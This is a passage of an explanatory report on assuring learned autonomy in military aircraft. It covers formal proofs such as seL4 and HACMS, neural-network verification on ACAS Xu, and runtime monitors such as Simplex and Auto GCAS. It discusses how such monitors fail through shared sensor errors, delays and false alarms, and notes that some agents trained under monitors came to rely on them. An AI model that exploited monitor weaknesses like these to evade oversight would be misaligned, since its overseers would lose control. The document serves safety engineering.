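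In theorem proving, a person builds a logical argument and a program checks each step. The argument can cover an unlimited number of states. For instance, the person might prove that a property holds at the start and that no step the software takes can break it. Theorem proving gives the strongest guarantees but needs scarce experts, and in 2017 it worked only for programs of up to about 100,000 lines.

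Reachability analysis suits things that vary continuously, such as position and speed. It computes a set that contains every state the system could enter. Suppose a jet is 8.0 to 8.1 kilometres from a boundary and flying straight at it, with an airspeed of 240 to 250 metres per second and a tailwind of up to 40 metres per second. Ten seconds later, it must be between 5.1 and 5.7 kilometres away. The analysis uses that whole range as the start of the next ten seconds, and so on. If the set never touches the boundary, the jet cannot reach it. A set that does touch the boundary may be a false alarm, because the set usually includes some states that the jet could never enter.

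### The Little Bird helicopter

The best-known military use of these methods was to protect against hacking. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, aimed to make such attacks much harder.

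Researchers started with a small quadcopter and proved that its software was memory-safe, which removes a large class of bugs that hackers exploit. They also proved that the software dropped any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that every valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually get to its motor controller. The attack team had the source code and six weeks to attack the quadcopter, but did not break in.

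For the larger vehicles, the researchers used seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Its developers had proved that its C code meets its specification and that, when suitably configured, it stops programs from altering or reading one another's data without permission. Boeing's engineers used seL4 to divide the helicopter's mission computer into compartments, one of which ran the unverified camera software on ordinary Linux.

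In February 2017, the helicopter flew itself around hills near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick. The attackers had all the code and full control of the camera compartment. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation. A safety pilot aboard never touched the controls. DARPA's *HACMS* reports two test pilots on the flight and says nobody has hacked the system since.

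In the programme's last phase, engineers added software that keeps the helicopter inside a set area, and proved that the software met its specification. Fisher and colleagues report that neither malware from a disloyal maintainer nor malware hidden in a camera module could then take the helicopter outside that area.

DARPA describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera compartment. That guarantee depended on several things that nobody had proved:

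- The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Attacks that needed physical access were out of scope, and so was radio jamming.
- There was no proof that the system as a whole was secure. The argument from seL4's properties to the security of the helicopter was informal.
- The proof that the system starts in the right configuration covered a precise model of the start-up program, but not its code.
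- The team wrote the mission manager in a language that prevents memory errors. This makes it hard to crash but does not show that it manages missions correctly.

The attackers could also still send false data from the camera to the mission manager, which had to check whatever it received. If the invented jet navigated partly by camera, an attacker confined to the camera compartment might still cause it to miscalculate its position.

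The failed attacks are test evidence, since they show only what certain skilled people could not do in the time they had. They are still impressive evidence, because the same kind of team had succeeded easily before the changes. The attacks also tested whether the researchers had overlooked an assumption, which no proof could check.

### DARPA's current programmes

The effort proof requires has limited its use. The seL4 team spent about two person-years designing and writing 10,000 lines of code, then 11 more proving them correct, and the proof ran to about 480,000 lines. Proofs also need rewriting whenever the code or the specification changes, according to ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024). The article reports a $6 million DARPA contract for BAE Systems under PROVERS, a programme meant to let ordinary software engineers use formal methods and to reduce the work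 of repairing proofs.

Another PROVERS team, led by Collins Aerospace, produced the result closest to a drone wingman. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that the team ran Collins's existing mission autonomy software, unmodified, inside an isolated compartment on seL4. In a simulation that included the real type of processor, the software completed a surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration. Two of its applications did not fit on a single processor core, so they ran elsewhere in the simulation while the team waited for seL4 to support several cores. The isolation limits what a hacked or faulty autonomy program can reach, but it does not affect whether the program chooses sensible routes.

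Progress in 2026 has mostly been in tools. At the seL4 Summit (2026), researchers from Kansas State University described a system in which AI agents draft models, properties, code and tests, and people review the work at set points. Collins Aerospace (2026) also proposes using language models to write specifications that people can inspect more easily than code. This could reduce the cost considerably. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but it will accept a correct proof of the wrong property, so people still have to read the properties closely. In July, Cofer, who leads the Collins team, acknowledged in CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026) that barriers to adoption remain in defence and aerospace.

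DARPA is also paying for trials on equipment already in service. In one, the Air Force is analysing old versions of the MQ-9 Reaper drone's software, from the user interface to the flight-control commands. Its chief engineer said in June 2025, before the experiment had run, that it would demonstrate that the tools find flaws better than conventional testing does. Under its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, DARPA gives each such project about 24 months and plans to measure resilience as well as the cost, time and expertise needed. Those measurements would help to settle a disagreement about how much extra work proof requires. DARPA's deputy director has claimed that a slightly higher initial investment practically eliminates debugging, but the seL4 team needed more than five times as long for the proof as for the code.

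None of these projects addresses the invented jet's learned planner. DARPA's *CLARA* programme joins machine learning to automated logical reasoning, on the premise that systems centred on machine learning typically have weak assurance. It was due to begin on 22 June 2026 (DARPA, 2026), so it is too early for results.

### Checking a neural network by hand

A tool can calculate what a neural network might output, even though nobody can read the network's weights as a design. For example, a planner might be a network with one input and two neurons. The input *w* is the wind speed towards the boundary, in tens of metres per second. The output *m* is the distance, in kilometres, that the planner keeps between its route and the boundary.

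a = max(0, w)

b = max(0, w − 2)

m = 6 + a − 2b

The property is that *m* is at least 5 kilometres for any wind from 0 to 40 metres per second (*w* from 0 to 4).

The quickest check follows the range of each quantity through the network. Here *a* lies between 0 and 4, and *b* between 0 and 2, so the smallest possible *m* seems to be 6 + 0 − 2 × 2 = 2. That is less than 5, but it isn't a counterexample, because *a* is 0 only in still air and *b* is 2 only in a 40 metre-per-second wind.

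Splitting the range at *w* = 2 gives tighter bounds. Below 2, the second neuron is off, so *m* = 6 + *w*, which lies between 6 and 8. Above 2, both neurons are on, so *m* = 6 + *w* − 2(*w* − 2) = 10 − *w*, which also lies between 6 and 8. The planner therefore always keeps at least 6 kilometres from the boundary, so the property holds.

The proof does not cover winds above 40 metres per second. In a wind of 55 metres per second, the planner keeps only 4.5 kilometres away. The proof also applies only to these weights. If retraining changes the −2 in the last line to −3, the distance at 40 metres per second falls to 4 kilometres, and the same check returns that wind as a counterexample.

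Each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Practical tools avoid most of these cases by showing that many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the range being checked, and by calculating tighter bounds before splitting the problem into cases.

### Collision avoidance and larger networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, became the standard test for these tools. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons. It took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each, and scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

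In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a tool called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved several of the properties, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on some. A single check could take from minutes to more than a day. Later tools settle nearly all of these checks in under two minutes each.

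These properties concern one piece of advice at a time, but a collision results from a series of decisions and the movements that follow them. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with a model of two aircraft in motion. Even under favourable assumptions, such as perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in collision. The result applies to the compressed early prototype, not to ACAS Xu as later developed, but it shows that the earlier proofs implied little about safety in flight.

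Verification tools now handle much larger networks, but mostly to prove modest properties. Since 2022, the benchmarks in an annual competition for these tools have included image classifiers with millions of parameters, including one with about 138 million. The tools usually check whether a network keeps the same label for one particular picture when some of its pixels change slightly. This covers a far smaller set of inputs than a proof about every encounter between two aircraft would.

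The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to what engineers can prove about the invented jet. Its planner has 512, not many more than an ACAS Xu network. Current tools could probably check many properties of a single route if the planner takes only a few inputs, such as wind, position and corridor width, but they may not be able to if it takes a detailed map with thousands of points. Checking a whole flight is harder in either case, because the analysis has to include the jet's response to each route, and small overestimates accumulate from minute to minute.

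### Valid proofs and unsafe aircraft

The ACAS Xu networks satisfied some properties that were too narrow to prevent collisions. A proof for the invented jet could also be too narrow if it showed only that every planned route lies inside the boundary. The jet does not follow its route exactly, so a strong wind could push it across the boundary even if the route stays inside.

A proof can also rest on a wrong model of the aircraft. The turning rule at the start of this section assumed a 60-degree bank. If the force later hangs missiles under the wings and limits the jet to 45 degrees, the worst-case turn takes 8.4 kilometres, and a jet that starts it 5 kilometres from the boundary will cross by more than 3 kilometres. The software is unchanged and the proof is still valid, but its model no longer matches the jet. A sensor model can go out of date in the same way if the position error grows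 beyond 50 metres.

Hardware causes a similar problem, because a driver, the program that operates a device, is correct only relative to some description of that device. When researchers from the company Galois verified a network driver for a system already in use, they had to model the device from its manufacturer's datasheet. A speaker at the seL4 Summit warned that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and his group derives its models from the chip's design files instead. Proofs about neural networks have a related problem, because verification tools often assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to construct images on which a network violated properties that a tool had certified.

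The clearest documented failure involves CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions and comes with a proof that the translation preserves their meaning. In 2011, John Regehr and his colleagues reported 325 bugs they had found in C compilers by compiling random programs. Some were in CompCert, either in its front end, which the proof did not cover, or in its model of the hardware, which the proof assumed was right. CompCert's developers later corrected and verified the front end.

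The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence in favour of proof. In about six years of processor time, Regehr's team found none of the errors in the proven part of CompCert that they had found in every other compiler they tested. The bugs they did find in CompCert were outside that part, in places that a careful reader of the proof's assumptions would have checked first.

Proving each part of an aircraft correct does not prove that the parts will work correctly together, because one proof may assume something that the others do not establish. The planner's proof might assume that the map is current, while the map software's proof shows only that the software displays whatever map the ground crew loaded. If the crew loads yesterday's map, both proofs are still valid, but the planner's proof no longer guarantees a correct plan.

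### Two claims about the airspace boundary

Suppose the invented jet's developers have flown it for 300,000 representative hours without a boundary breach, and have also proved that its planner and flight controls keep it inside that boundary under stated assumptions.

| | Probabilistically predictable | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | With 95 per cent confidence, the jet breaches its airspace no more than once per 100,000 flight hours in the conditions sampled | The jet never crosses the boundary stored on board if the wind is at most 40 metres per second, the position error is at most 50 metres, the jet can bank to 60 degrees and the hardware works correctly |
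| What would refute it | Many more breaches than the rate allows, or evidence that the sample was unrepresentative | One breach while every assumption held, or a mistake in the proof |
| What would not refute it | One breach | A breach during a 45 metre-per-second wind |
| After developers retrain the planner | The hours describe the old planner, so the count restarts unless someone can justify carrying it over | The proof no longer applies until a tool checks the new weights |
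| After a change to the camera software | The hours still count only if engineers can show that the change cannot affect the route | The proof stands if the camera software is isolated and no assumption depends on it |

A statistical claim is hard to refute with a few breaches. If the jet's true breach rate were exactly at the limit, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of seven or more breaches in the next 300,000 hours, so officials might reasonably wait for that many before rejecting the claim. One well-documented breach is enough to overturn a proof, but investigators would have to establish that every assumption held at the time. They can do that only if the jet recorded the wind, its position error and its angle of bank.

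After an update, proof is usually easier to redo than flight testing. Rerunning an automatic check on a retrained network may take minutes or days, compared with decades of test flying. Proofs built by hand are slower to repair, although Fisher and colleagues point out that a proof assistant can replay an old proof and identify the steps that no longer work. The automatic check might also find a counterexample or fail to finish. In either case, the developers would know that the retrained planner lacked a guarantee the old one had.

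The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. If the proof is sound, the jet can breach its airspace only when an assumption fails, so testers can concentrate on how often assumptions fail. If they fail once per 1,000 flight hours, and one failure in 100 leads to a breach, the jet would breach its airspace once per 100,000 hours, which just meets the limit. Testers could support the first figure with 3,000 flight hours without a failure, and the second with 300 trials in which they deliberately break an assumption and the jet stays inside its airspace. They would then have at least 90 per cent confidence that both figures hold, without flying 300,000 hours.

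This saving depends on the 300 trials resembling the failures that occur in service, which is difficult to ensure when an enemy chooses those failures. If one failure in 50 led to a breach, the jet would exceed its limit by a factor of two. The calculation also leaves out any assumption that the engineers never wrote down. Long flight trials can expose such an assumption by accident, which is a good reason to continue them even when there is a proof.

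### Why "correctly recognised" is harder to prove

"The aircraft stayed inside this boundary" is easy to state mathematically. The boundary is a list of coordinates, the aircraft's position is a point, and a short calculation determines whether the point is inside the boundary. Two engineers who know the aircraft's true position will always agree on the answer.

There is no such calculation for "the target was recognised correctly". Even for a small infrared image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. To prove that a network recognises tanks correctly, engineers would need a rule that determines which of those images show a tank. If they had a reliable rule, they could use it on the aircraft instead of the network.

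Even conventional software is harder to prove correct when its correct behaviour is harder to write down. Fisher and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years and the seL4 microkernel about 13. A correct compiler can be described in one short statement, that it preserves the meaning of a program. Describing everything a correct microkernel does is possible but takes far longer. "Tank" is defined only by a collection of examples and people's judgement about them.

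An image lacks some of the information needed to judge a target. A decoy may look identical to a real vehicle, and a photograph cannot show whether the crew has just surrendered. The Department of Defense lists subjective, untestable and poorly defined requirements among the common problems in testing autonomous systems, and target recognition is especially prone to them.

Engineers can prove substitutes for accuracy, such as that a network gives the same label to a particular photograph when every pixel changes by up to 1 per cent. This protects against some noise and tampering, but a network that consistently labels a school bus as a tank could still pass. To measure accuracy, testers have to rely on statistics from labelled images, and a representative sample is difficult to choose.

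They can also prove properties of what happens after recognition. "The weapon never fires without an operator's command for this target" refers to messages and their order, which software can check. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* reports a similar result for the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. An attack team that got into the vehicle's system could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. On an armed jet, a proof like that would stop a mistaken label from leading to an attack without a person's approval, but the person could still believe the label and approve the attack.

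## Runtime monitors that limit an unproved controller

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned planner is safe can put a simpler monitor between it and the flight controls, and assure the monitor instead. They call this runtime assurance. Britain's Military Aviation Authority favours such safeguards for learned software.

On the invented jet, the arrangement would have four parts:

- The unproved controller is the learned planner, which looks for fast and economical routes.
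- The monitor reads the jet's position, speed and heading and checks each command from the planner.
- The switch connects either the planner or the backup to the flight controls.
- The backup is a short hand-written program that turns the jet away from the boundary and flies it to a holding area.

Only the last three need a high level of assurance. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes this division as a way to isolate the unverified parts of a control system. The division also makes updates easier. The Department of Defense notes that a monitor can surround any algorithm that fits its interface, so developers can keep the same monitor when they retrain the planner.

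### Acting while the backup can still cope

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, Simplex, in the 1990s. A Simplex monitor has to switch from the planner to the backup before the planner does something dangerous, because afterwards the backup may be unable to keep the aircraft safe.

The jet's state is "recoverable" if the backup could keep it inside the boundary from then on, given any wind and position error within the stated limits. The monitor passes a command only if the jet will still be recoverable at the next check. Otherwise, it switches to the backup. A jet that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, because the monitor blocks any command that would make it unrecoverable. This holds for any planner, even one that chooses routes at random.

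*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes explicit from implicit monitoring. With explicit monitoring, engineers work out the recoverable states in advance, and the monitor checks whether the aircraft is in one of them. With implicit monitoring, the monitor simulates the backup controller's manoeuvre during the flight to check whether it would still work. Implicit monitoring handles changes in the shape of the airspace better, but it needs more computing power, and its simulation must end in a state known to be safe.

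For the jet, recoverability depends mainly on how tightly it can turn. At speed *v* and bank angle *φ*, with *g* for gravity, the turn radius is

r = v² ÷ (g tan φ) = 250² ÷ (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 3,700 metres

The monitor must act before the jet reaches that distance from the boundary, with the same allowances for wind, position error and a one-second delay that brought the total to 5 kilometres in the hazard analysis. The turn itself uses slightly less than its radius because the jet must turn about 99 degrees, not 90, to stop the wind pushing it onwards, so it ends the turn moving away from the boundary relative to the air.

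The monitor has to calculate the distance from the jet's actual speed and heading rather than use 5 kilometres everywhere. The turn radius grows with the square of the speed, so if the planner accelerated to 300 metres per second, the radius alone would be 5.3 kilometres and a monitor with a fixed 5-kilometre limit would act too late. In a corridor 5 kilometres wide, the jet is never more than 2.5 kilometres from an edge, so the same monitor would intervene almost constantly. Yet a jet drifting towards the edge at 10 degrees needs only about 340 metres to turn away, even with the same wind, delay and position error. Calculating the distance makes the monitor more useful but more complicated to verify.

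### Altering the command instead of replacing it

A Simplex monitor takes the planner's command or the backup's, with nothing in between. An active set invariance filter changes the planner's command by the smallest amount that safety requires. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here *u_des* is the command the planner outputs, *u* is the command the filter sends, and *h* measures the remaining safety margin. The constraint lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly as it approaches zero.

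Suppose *h* is the jet's distance from the boundary minus 5 kilometres, and *α* is 1 ÷ 40 per second. The jet may then approach the boundary no faster than *h* ÷ 40. At 15 kilometres, that is 250 metres per second, so the filter still allows the planner to fly the jet straight at the boundary. At 11 kilometres, the limit is 150 metres per second, and the filter turns the jet 53 degrees to one side. At 5 kilometres, the jet has to fly parallel to the boundary. The filter doesn't change a command to fly parallel at any of these distances. This example leaves out wind and the time the jet takes to change heading, which a real filter would have to include.

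The filter often lets the mission continue where Simplex would abandon it. However, it begins to interfere 15 kilometres from the boundary instead of 5, and its designers must show that it will always solve the optimisation in time. Simplex's switch to one fixed manoeuvre is easier to analyse and leaves a clear record of when the planner went wrong. The filter's frequent small corrections could hide a deteriorating planner unless someone reviews their size and number.

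Either kind of monitor can affect what a planner learns. In 2022, Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues trained agents with and without monitors and found that some of those trained with monitors came to depend on them. If the invented jet's planner trains with the monitor running and isn't penalized for triggering it, its normal route may come to rely on the monitor to turn the jet at the boundary.

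### A standard and a proposal for refuelling

In 2017, ASTM International, an industry standards body, published F3269, a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft with complex software. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes its architecture as independent monitoring, prediction and fail-safe recovery. In the paper's example, the monitor checks both the inputs to a neural network, such as whether a sensor reading is changing impossibly fast, and its outputs. If an output falls outside fixed limits, the monitor can flag an error or send its own safe command.

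The monitor is deterministic, so developers can assure it under existing rules such as MIL-STD-882E and DO-178C, which would treat it as safety-critical. F3269 therefore moves the hardest certification work from the network, which nobody can fully analyse, to the monitor, which engineers know how to check.

Costello and Adams report how officials and engineers from the US services, NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration, industry and universities applied this idea at a summit in June 2021. Their example was an unsupervised, uncrewed aircraft refuelling from a hose behind a tanker. Satellite navigation would bring the aircraft to 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue, the basket at the end of the hose. A learned vision system would then guide its probe into the drogue. A conventional monitor would keep the aircraft out of a zone around the tanker and inside a "corridor of autonomy", where the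 learned system was allowed to act.

Uncrewed aircraft had already shown that they could refuel this way, but only under interim clearances with extra precautions. The summit agreed that the corridor was the key to a permanent clearance. That seems reasonable for the risk of hitting the tanker. But the drogue is inside the corridor, so the monitor would not stop the vision system from making the aircraft hit the drogue too hard or miss it. The proposal also uses satellite navigation to position the aircraft and to define the corridor, so an error could affect both.

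Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, sponsored a fuller set of arguments for such designs. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a safety-case template in which separate guards cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the invented jet, these might check the wind, the navigation equipment and the planned route. Assessors using the template also list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. An obvious one for the jet is that its planner and monitor might use the same wrong position.

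### When one error defeats both parts

Suppose the planner heads for a breach once in 100 flight hours, which is ten times as often as the hazard analysis allowed, and the monitor misses one of these demands in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the breach rate is

(1 ÷ 100) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 100,000 per flight hour

The jet just meets its limit, provided that nothing else ever causes a breach. Now suppose that in 1 per cent of demands, a position error misleads the planner and also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest:

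(1 ÷ 100) × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 in 10,000 per flight hour

That is one breach every 9,100 hours, about eleven times the limit. Improving the monitor's own software would barely help, because the shared error would still cause a breach every 10,000 hours even if the monitor never missed an ordinary demand.

A second, independent source of position would help much more. If it revealed 99 per cent of the shared errors in time for the jet to turn away safely, the breach rate would fall to about 1.1 times the limit. But testers would struggle to show that undetected shared errors are this rare by counting them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they affect no more than one demand in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 demands without one, which would take 3 million flight hours at one demand per 100 hours. The evidence for independence therefore has to come largely from the design,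 such as separate sensors, power supplies and computers, and from tests in which engineers deliberately corrupt one source at a time.

### Automatic recovery on US fighters

The comparable monitor with the longest service record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on crewed fighters, which monitors a pilot's flying rather than a learned planner's. It predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data and the aircraft's performance, then compares that path with a digital terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, if a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It acts without pilot input, but the pilot can override it.

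Engineers on the programme ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Avoiding collisions ranks last because a false recovery can also be dangerous. For example, a sudden 5 g pull during close formation flying could cause an accident. Waiting until the last instant reduces these nuisance activations but leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

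Before the system entered service, a joint Air Force and NASA team flew 141 hours of tests in which it made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some in the Sierra Nevada mountains, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. If every recovery worked and the tests represented real emergencies, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in no more than about one in 530 recoveries. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 Block 40 and 50 fighters in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, one of them during a steep strafing attack.

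Published counts of later saves differ:

| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier article from the Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL, whose latest confirmed save was in July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 |

Lockheed Martin gives the highest count, but the company makes the system and does not date the figure. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) says the service is expanding and upgrading the system but gives no new total.

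The 13 lives saved are a strong reason to fit Auto GCAS, but 12 saves are too few to say much about its reliability. Even if it had worked every time an aircraft needed it, that record alone would show only that it fails in no more than about 22 per cent of emergencies. AFRL says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type, but confirming this from service experience would take about 150 successes in a row. Neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin gives a rate of nuisance activations with its count of saves, so an official cannot tell from these figures how often the system interrupted pilots who were in no danger.

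### Crashes outside its reach

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL says account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. The laboratory has developed a combined system for avoiding ground and air collisions and tested it successfully in 2017. The terrain map is already on board, but the system must also receive the correct position of another fighter within moments. At the time of AFRL's article, the Air Force could not put the combined system into service because it lacked a fast, encrypted data link for aircraft to exchange their positions.

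Lost navigation data is a more worrying problem for the invented jet. In December 2023, an F-16C flying through dense cloud near Kunsan, South Korea, lost its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit, and with it the main flight instruments. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* explains that a faulty standby instrument then helped disorient the pilot, who ejected safely before the jet hit the sea. The account does not mention Auto GCAS, but the system depends on navigation data, so it probably could not have helped, even though disorientation is one of the dangers it is meant to counter.

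A Taiwanese F-16V disappeared at night on 6 January 2026 after its pilot reported a mission computer fault and could no longer see his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. A former F-16 instructor argued in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system would not have worked anyway if the mission computer had failed, because it uses that computer's data. If he is right, a single fault would have deprived both the pilot and the monitor of the information they needed, like the shared position error on the invented jet.

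A month earlier, another Taiwanese F-16V pilot had lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. The jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before the pilot of an accompanying aircraft woke him with repeated radio calls. Auto GCAS should be good at preventing such a crash, because the aircraft and its sensors were apparently still working. But Taiwan's older jets have partly analogue flight controls, so fitting the system requires new wiring and a special computer. The United States released new flight software in July 2026, and the two sides were still testing it in October, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

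The Air Force introduced the system on the F-35 in 2019, and the Navy is about to begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Each type turns and climbs differently, so the saves on the F-16 do not show that the system will intervene at the right time on the others.

### Why terrain is an easy case

Runtime monitors are unusually well suited to preventing collisions with terrain. The ground is fixed and mapped, and hitting it is unambiguously a failure. The aircraft's speed, attitude and performance determine the last safe moment to pull up, and climbing is nearly always a safe response. An airspace boundary has most of these advantages, but airspace controllers can move it.

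Runtime monitors are hard to apply to tactics because engineers rarely have a clear set of recoverable states to give them. Suppose an uncrewed jet's mission autonomy flies it towards an enemy fighter. This could be a blunder or the best way to protect another aircraft, depending on what missiles the enemy carries and what its pilot will do next. Turning away could expose the jet to a shot from behind. Even experienced pilots might disagree about when the danger became too great. The Department of Defense calls defining the safety boundary "a significant challenge" even in general, because the boundary has many dimensions and the monitor has to check it in real time.

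Neither a monitor nor a proof has a rule for recognising targets correctly. A monitor could still enforce simpler rules, such as forbidding weapon release outside a set area or within a certain distance of a listed hospital. These rules would prevent some terrible mistakes, but they would still allow a strike on a wrongly identified lorry inside the permitted area.

### Tests over untrusted controllers

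Auto GCAS monitors human pilots, whose mistakes differ from those of learned software. Far fewer quantitative results are public for monitors over learned flight controllers. A useful 2019 simulation used SOTER, a system that places Simplex-style monitors over any planning or control software its designers do not trust, learned or not.

Ankush Desai of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues simulated a surveillance drone flying through a city for 104 hours while obstacles changed position. The trusted controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the untrusted software stayed in control for more than 96 per cent of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch to a trusted controller, but the computer did not run that controller soon enough for the drone to recover. The researchers believed that an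 operating system with guaranteed timing would have prevented these crashes.

On the hypothetical jet, each extra second of delay uses as much as 290 metres, so the one-second allowance must include the time the computer takes to start the backup. Tests that check only whether the monitor's output is correct would miss this delay.

The Department of Defense also recommends using monitors to make testing safer. With a reliable backup that can recover the aircraft, testers can explore more aggressive behaviour and unusual cases.

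### Needless takeovers and competing monitors

A monitor checks so often that even a tiny false-alarm rate matters. At ten checks a second, the invented jet's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the monitor would take over needlessly about once every 28 hours. The planner heads for a real breach only once in 100 hours, so nearly four in five takeovers would be needless. In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters, for example when a sensor gives several bad readings in a row. Requiring two or three bad readings before acting would prevent many isolated false alarms, but the monitor would respond more slowly.

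Needless takeovers can do harm beyond losing missions. A supervisor who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore them, or commanders may ask for a way to switch the monitor off. A requirement that the monitor stop at least 995 of every 1,000 crossing routes therefore needs a matching limit on how often it takes over when the route is safe.

Adding monitors for terrain, traffic, fuel and weather creates conflicts between monitors. Suppose the jet is approaching its boundary with an airliner beside it, on the side away from the boundary. The boundary monitor commands a turn inwards, and a tenth of a second later the traffic monitor commands a turn back. If the two keep alternating control, the jet may fly almost straight ahead and cross the boundary. Each monitor would pass its own tests, so engineers also need to test the combinations in which two or more could act at once. With five monitors,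 there are 26 such combinations.

One solution is to rank the monitors by the harm they prevent. Only one in 1,000 of the invented jet's airspace breaches is fatal, whereas hitting an airliner would probably kill everyone aboard, so avoiding traffic should take priority over staying inside the boundary. Another solution is to put every limit into a single filter that searches for a command satisfying all of them, but the filter still needs a ranking for cases where no such command exists. If traffic blocked the turn once in every 1,000 times it was needed, the jet would have one additional breach per 100,000 hours even with every component working properly, which would be enough to use up its limit on breaches.

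### Missions with no safe fallback

A ground robot can usually stop, but a jet must keep flying, so its backup has to lead to a landing before the fuel runs out. The backup also needs room for the jet to circle. At 250 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, a holding circle is 7.4 kilometres across, too wide for a 5-kilometre corridor. Slowing to 150 metres per second would reduce it to about 2.6 kilometres, if the jet could bank that steeply at that speed without stalling. If no holding circle fits, the backup needs a checked route along the corridor to somewhere wider.

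Jamming can make a good fallback unsafe. Without satellite navigation, a typical inertial unit drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, which would exceed the jet's 50-metre error allowance in under two minutes. The monitor could widen its margin over time, to almost a kilometre after half an hour, but a narrow corridor might not have room for that. The human supervisor is not a dependable backup either, because the same jamming may cut the data link.

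Some tasks include a period when the jet cannot abort. During a very low pass through a valley, the jet may have no room to turn and too little power to climb out. After releasing a weapon, the jet cannot recall it unless the weapon has its own means of aborting. Under the Simplex rule, a monitor would keep the jet from entering such a period, which in practice would rule out the mission.

To fly the mission anyway, a force has to let the planner operate without a monitor for that period and justify doing so with evidence about the planner alone. If the jet spent 1 per cent of its flight hours this way, and the planner headed for a breach once in 100 of those hours, there would be one breach per 10,000 flight hours, ten times the limit. To keep breaches from these periods to a tenth of the limit, the jet could fly without a fallback for only six minutes in every 1,000 flight hours.

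## Flight trials of autonomous combat aircraft

Testers can usually give an aircraft a safe fallback that it may not have on a mission, by putting a pilot aboard, clearing the airspace, or both. This lets them fly software that nobody could yet approve for service, then remove the protections one at a time as they gain confidence in it.

### From simulator to uncrewed flight

Testers usually work through four stages:

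1. In simulation, the autonomy software flies a simulated aircraft, often millions of times.
2. On the ground, the software runs on the aircraft's real computers while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. This can expose commands that arrive too late, which a simulation on faster computers might hide.
3. On a surrogate aircraft, the software flies a crewed jet whose safety pilot can take over.
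4. In uncrewed flight, the aircraft stays in cleared airspace, within limits on speed, height and manoeuvres that testers widen step by step.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists precautions for testing a neural network on a crewed surrogate. The test team would plan and simulate every scenario before flying it. It would set a minimum altitude to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and would fly only in clear weather. These precautions are sensible, but the flights would provide no evidence about how the network performs at low altitude or in cloud.

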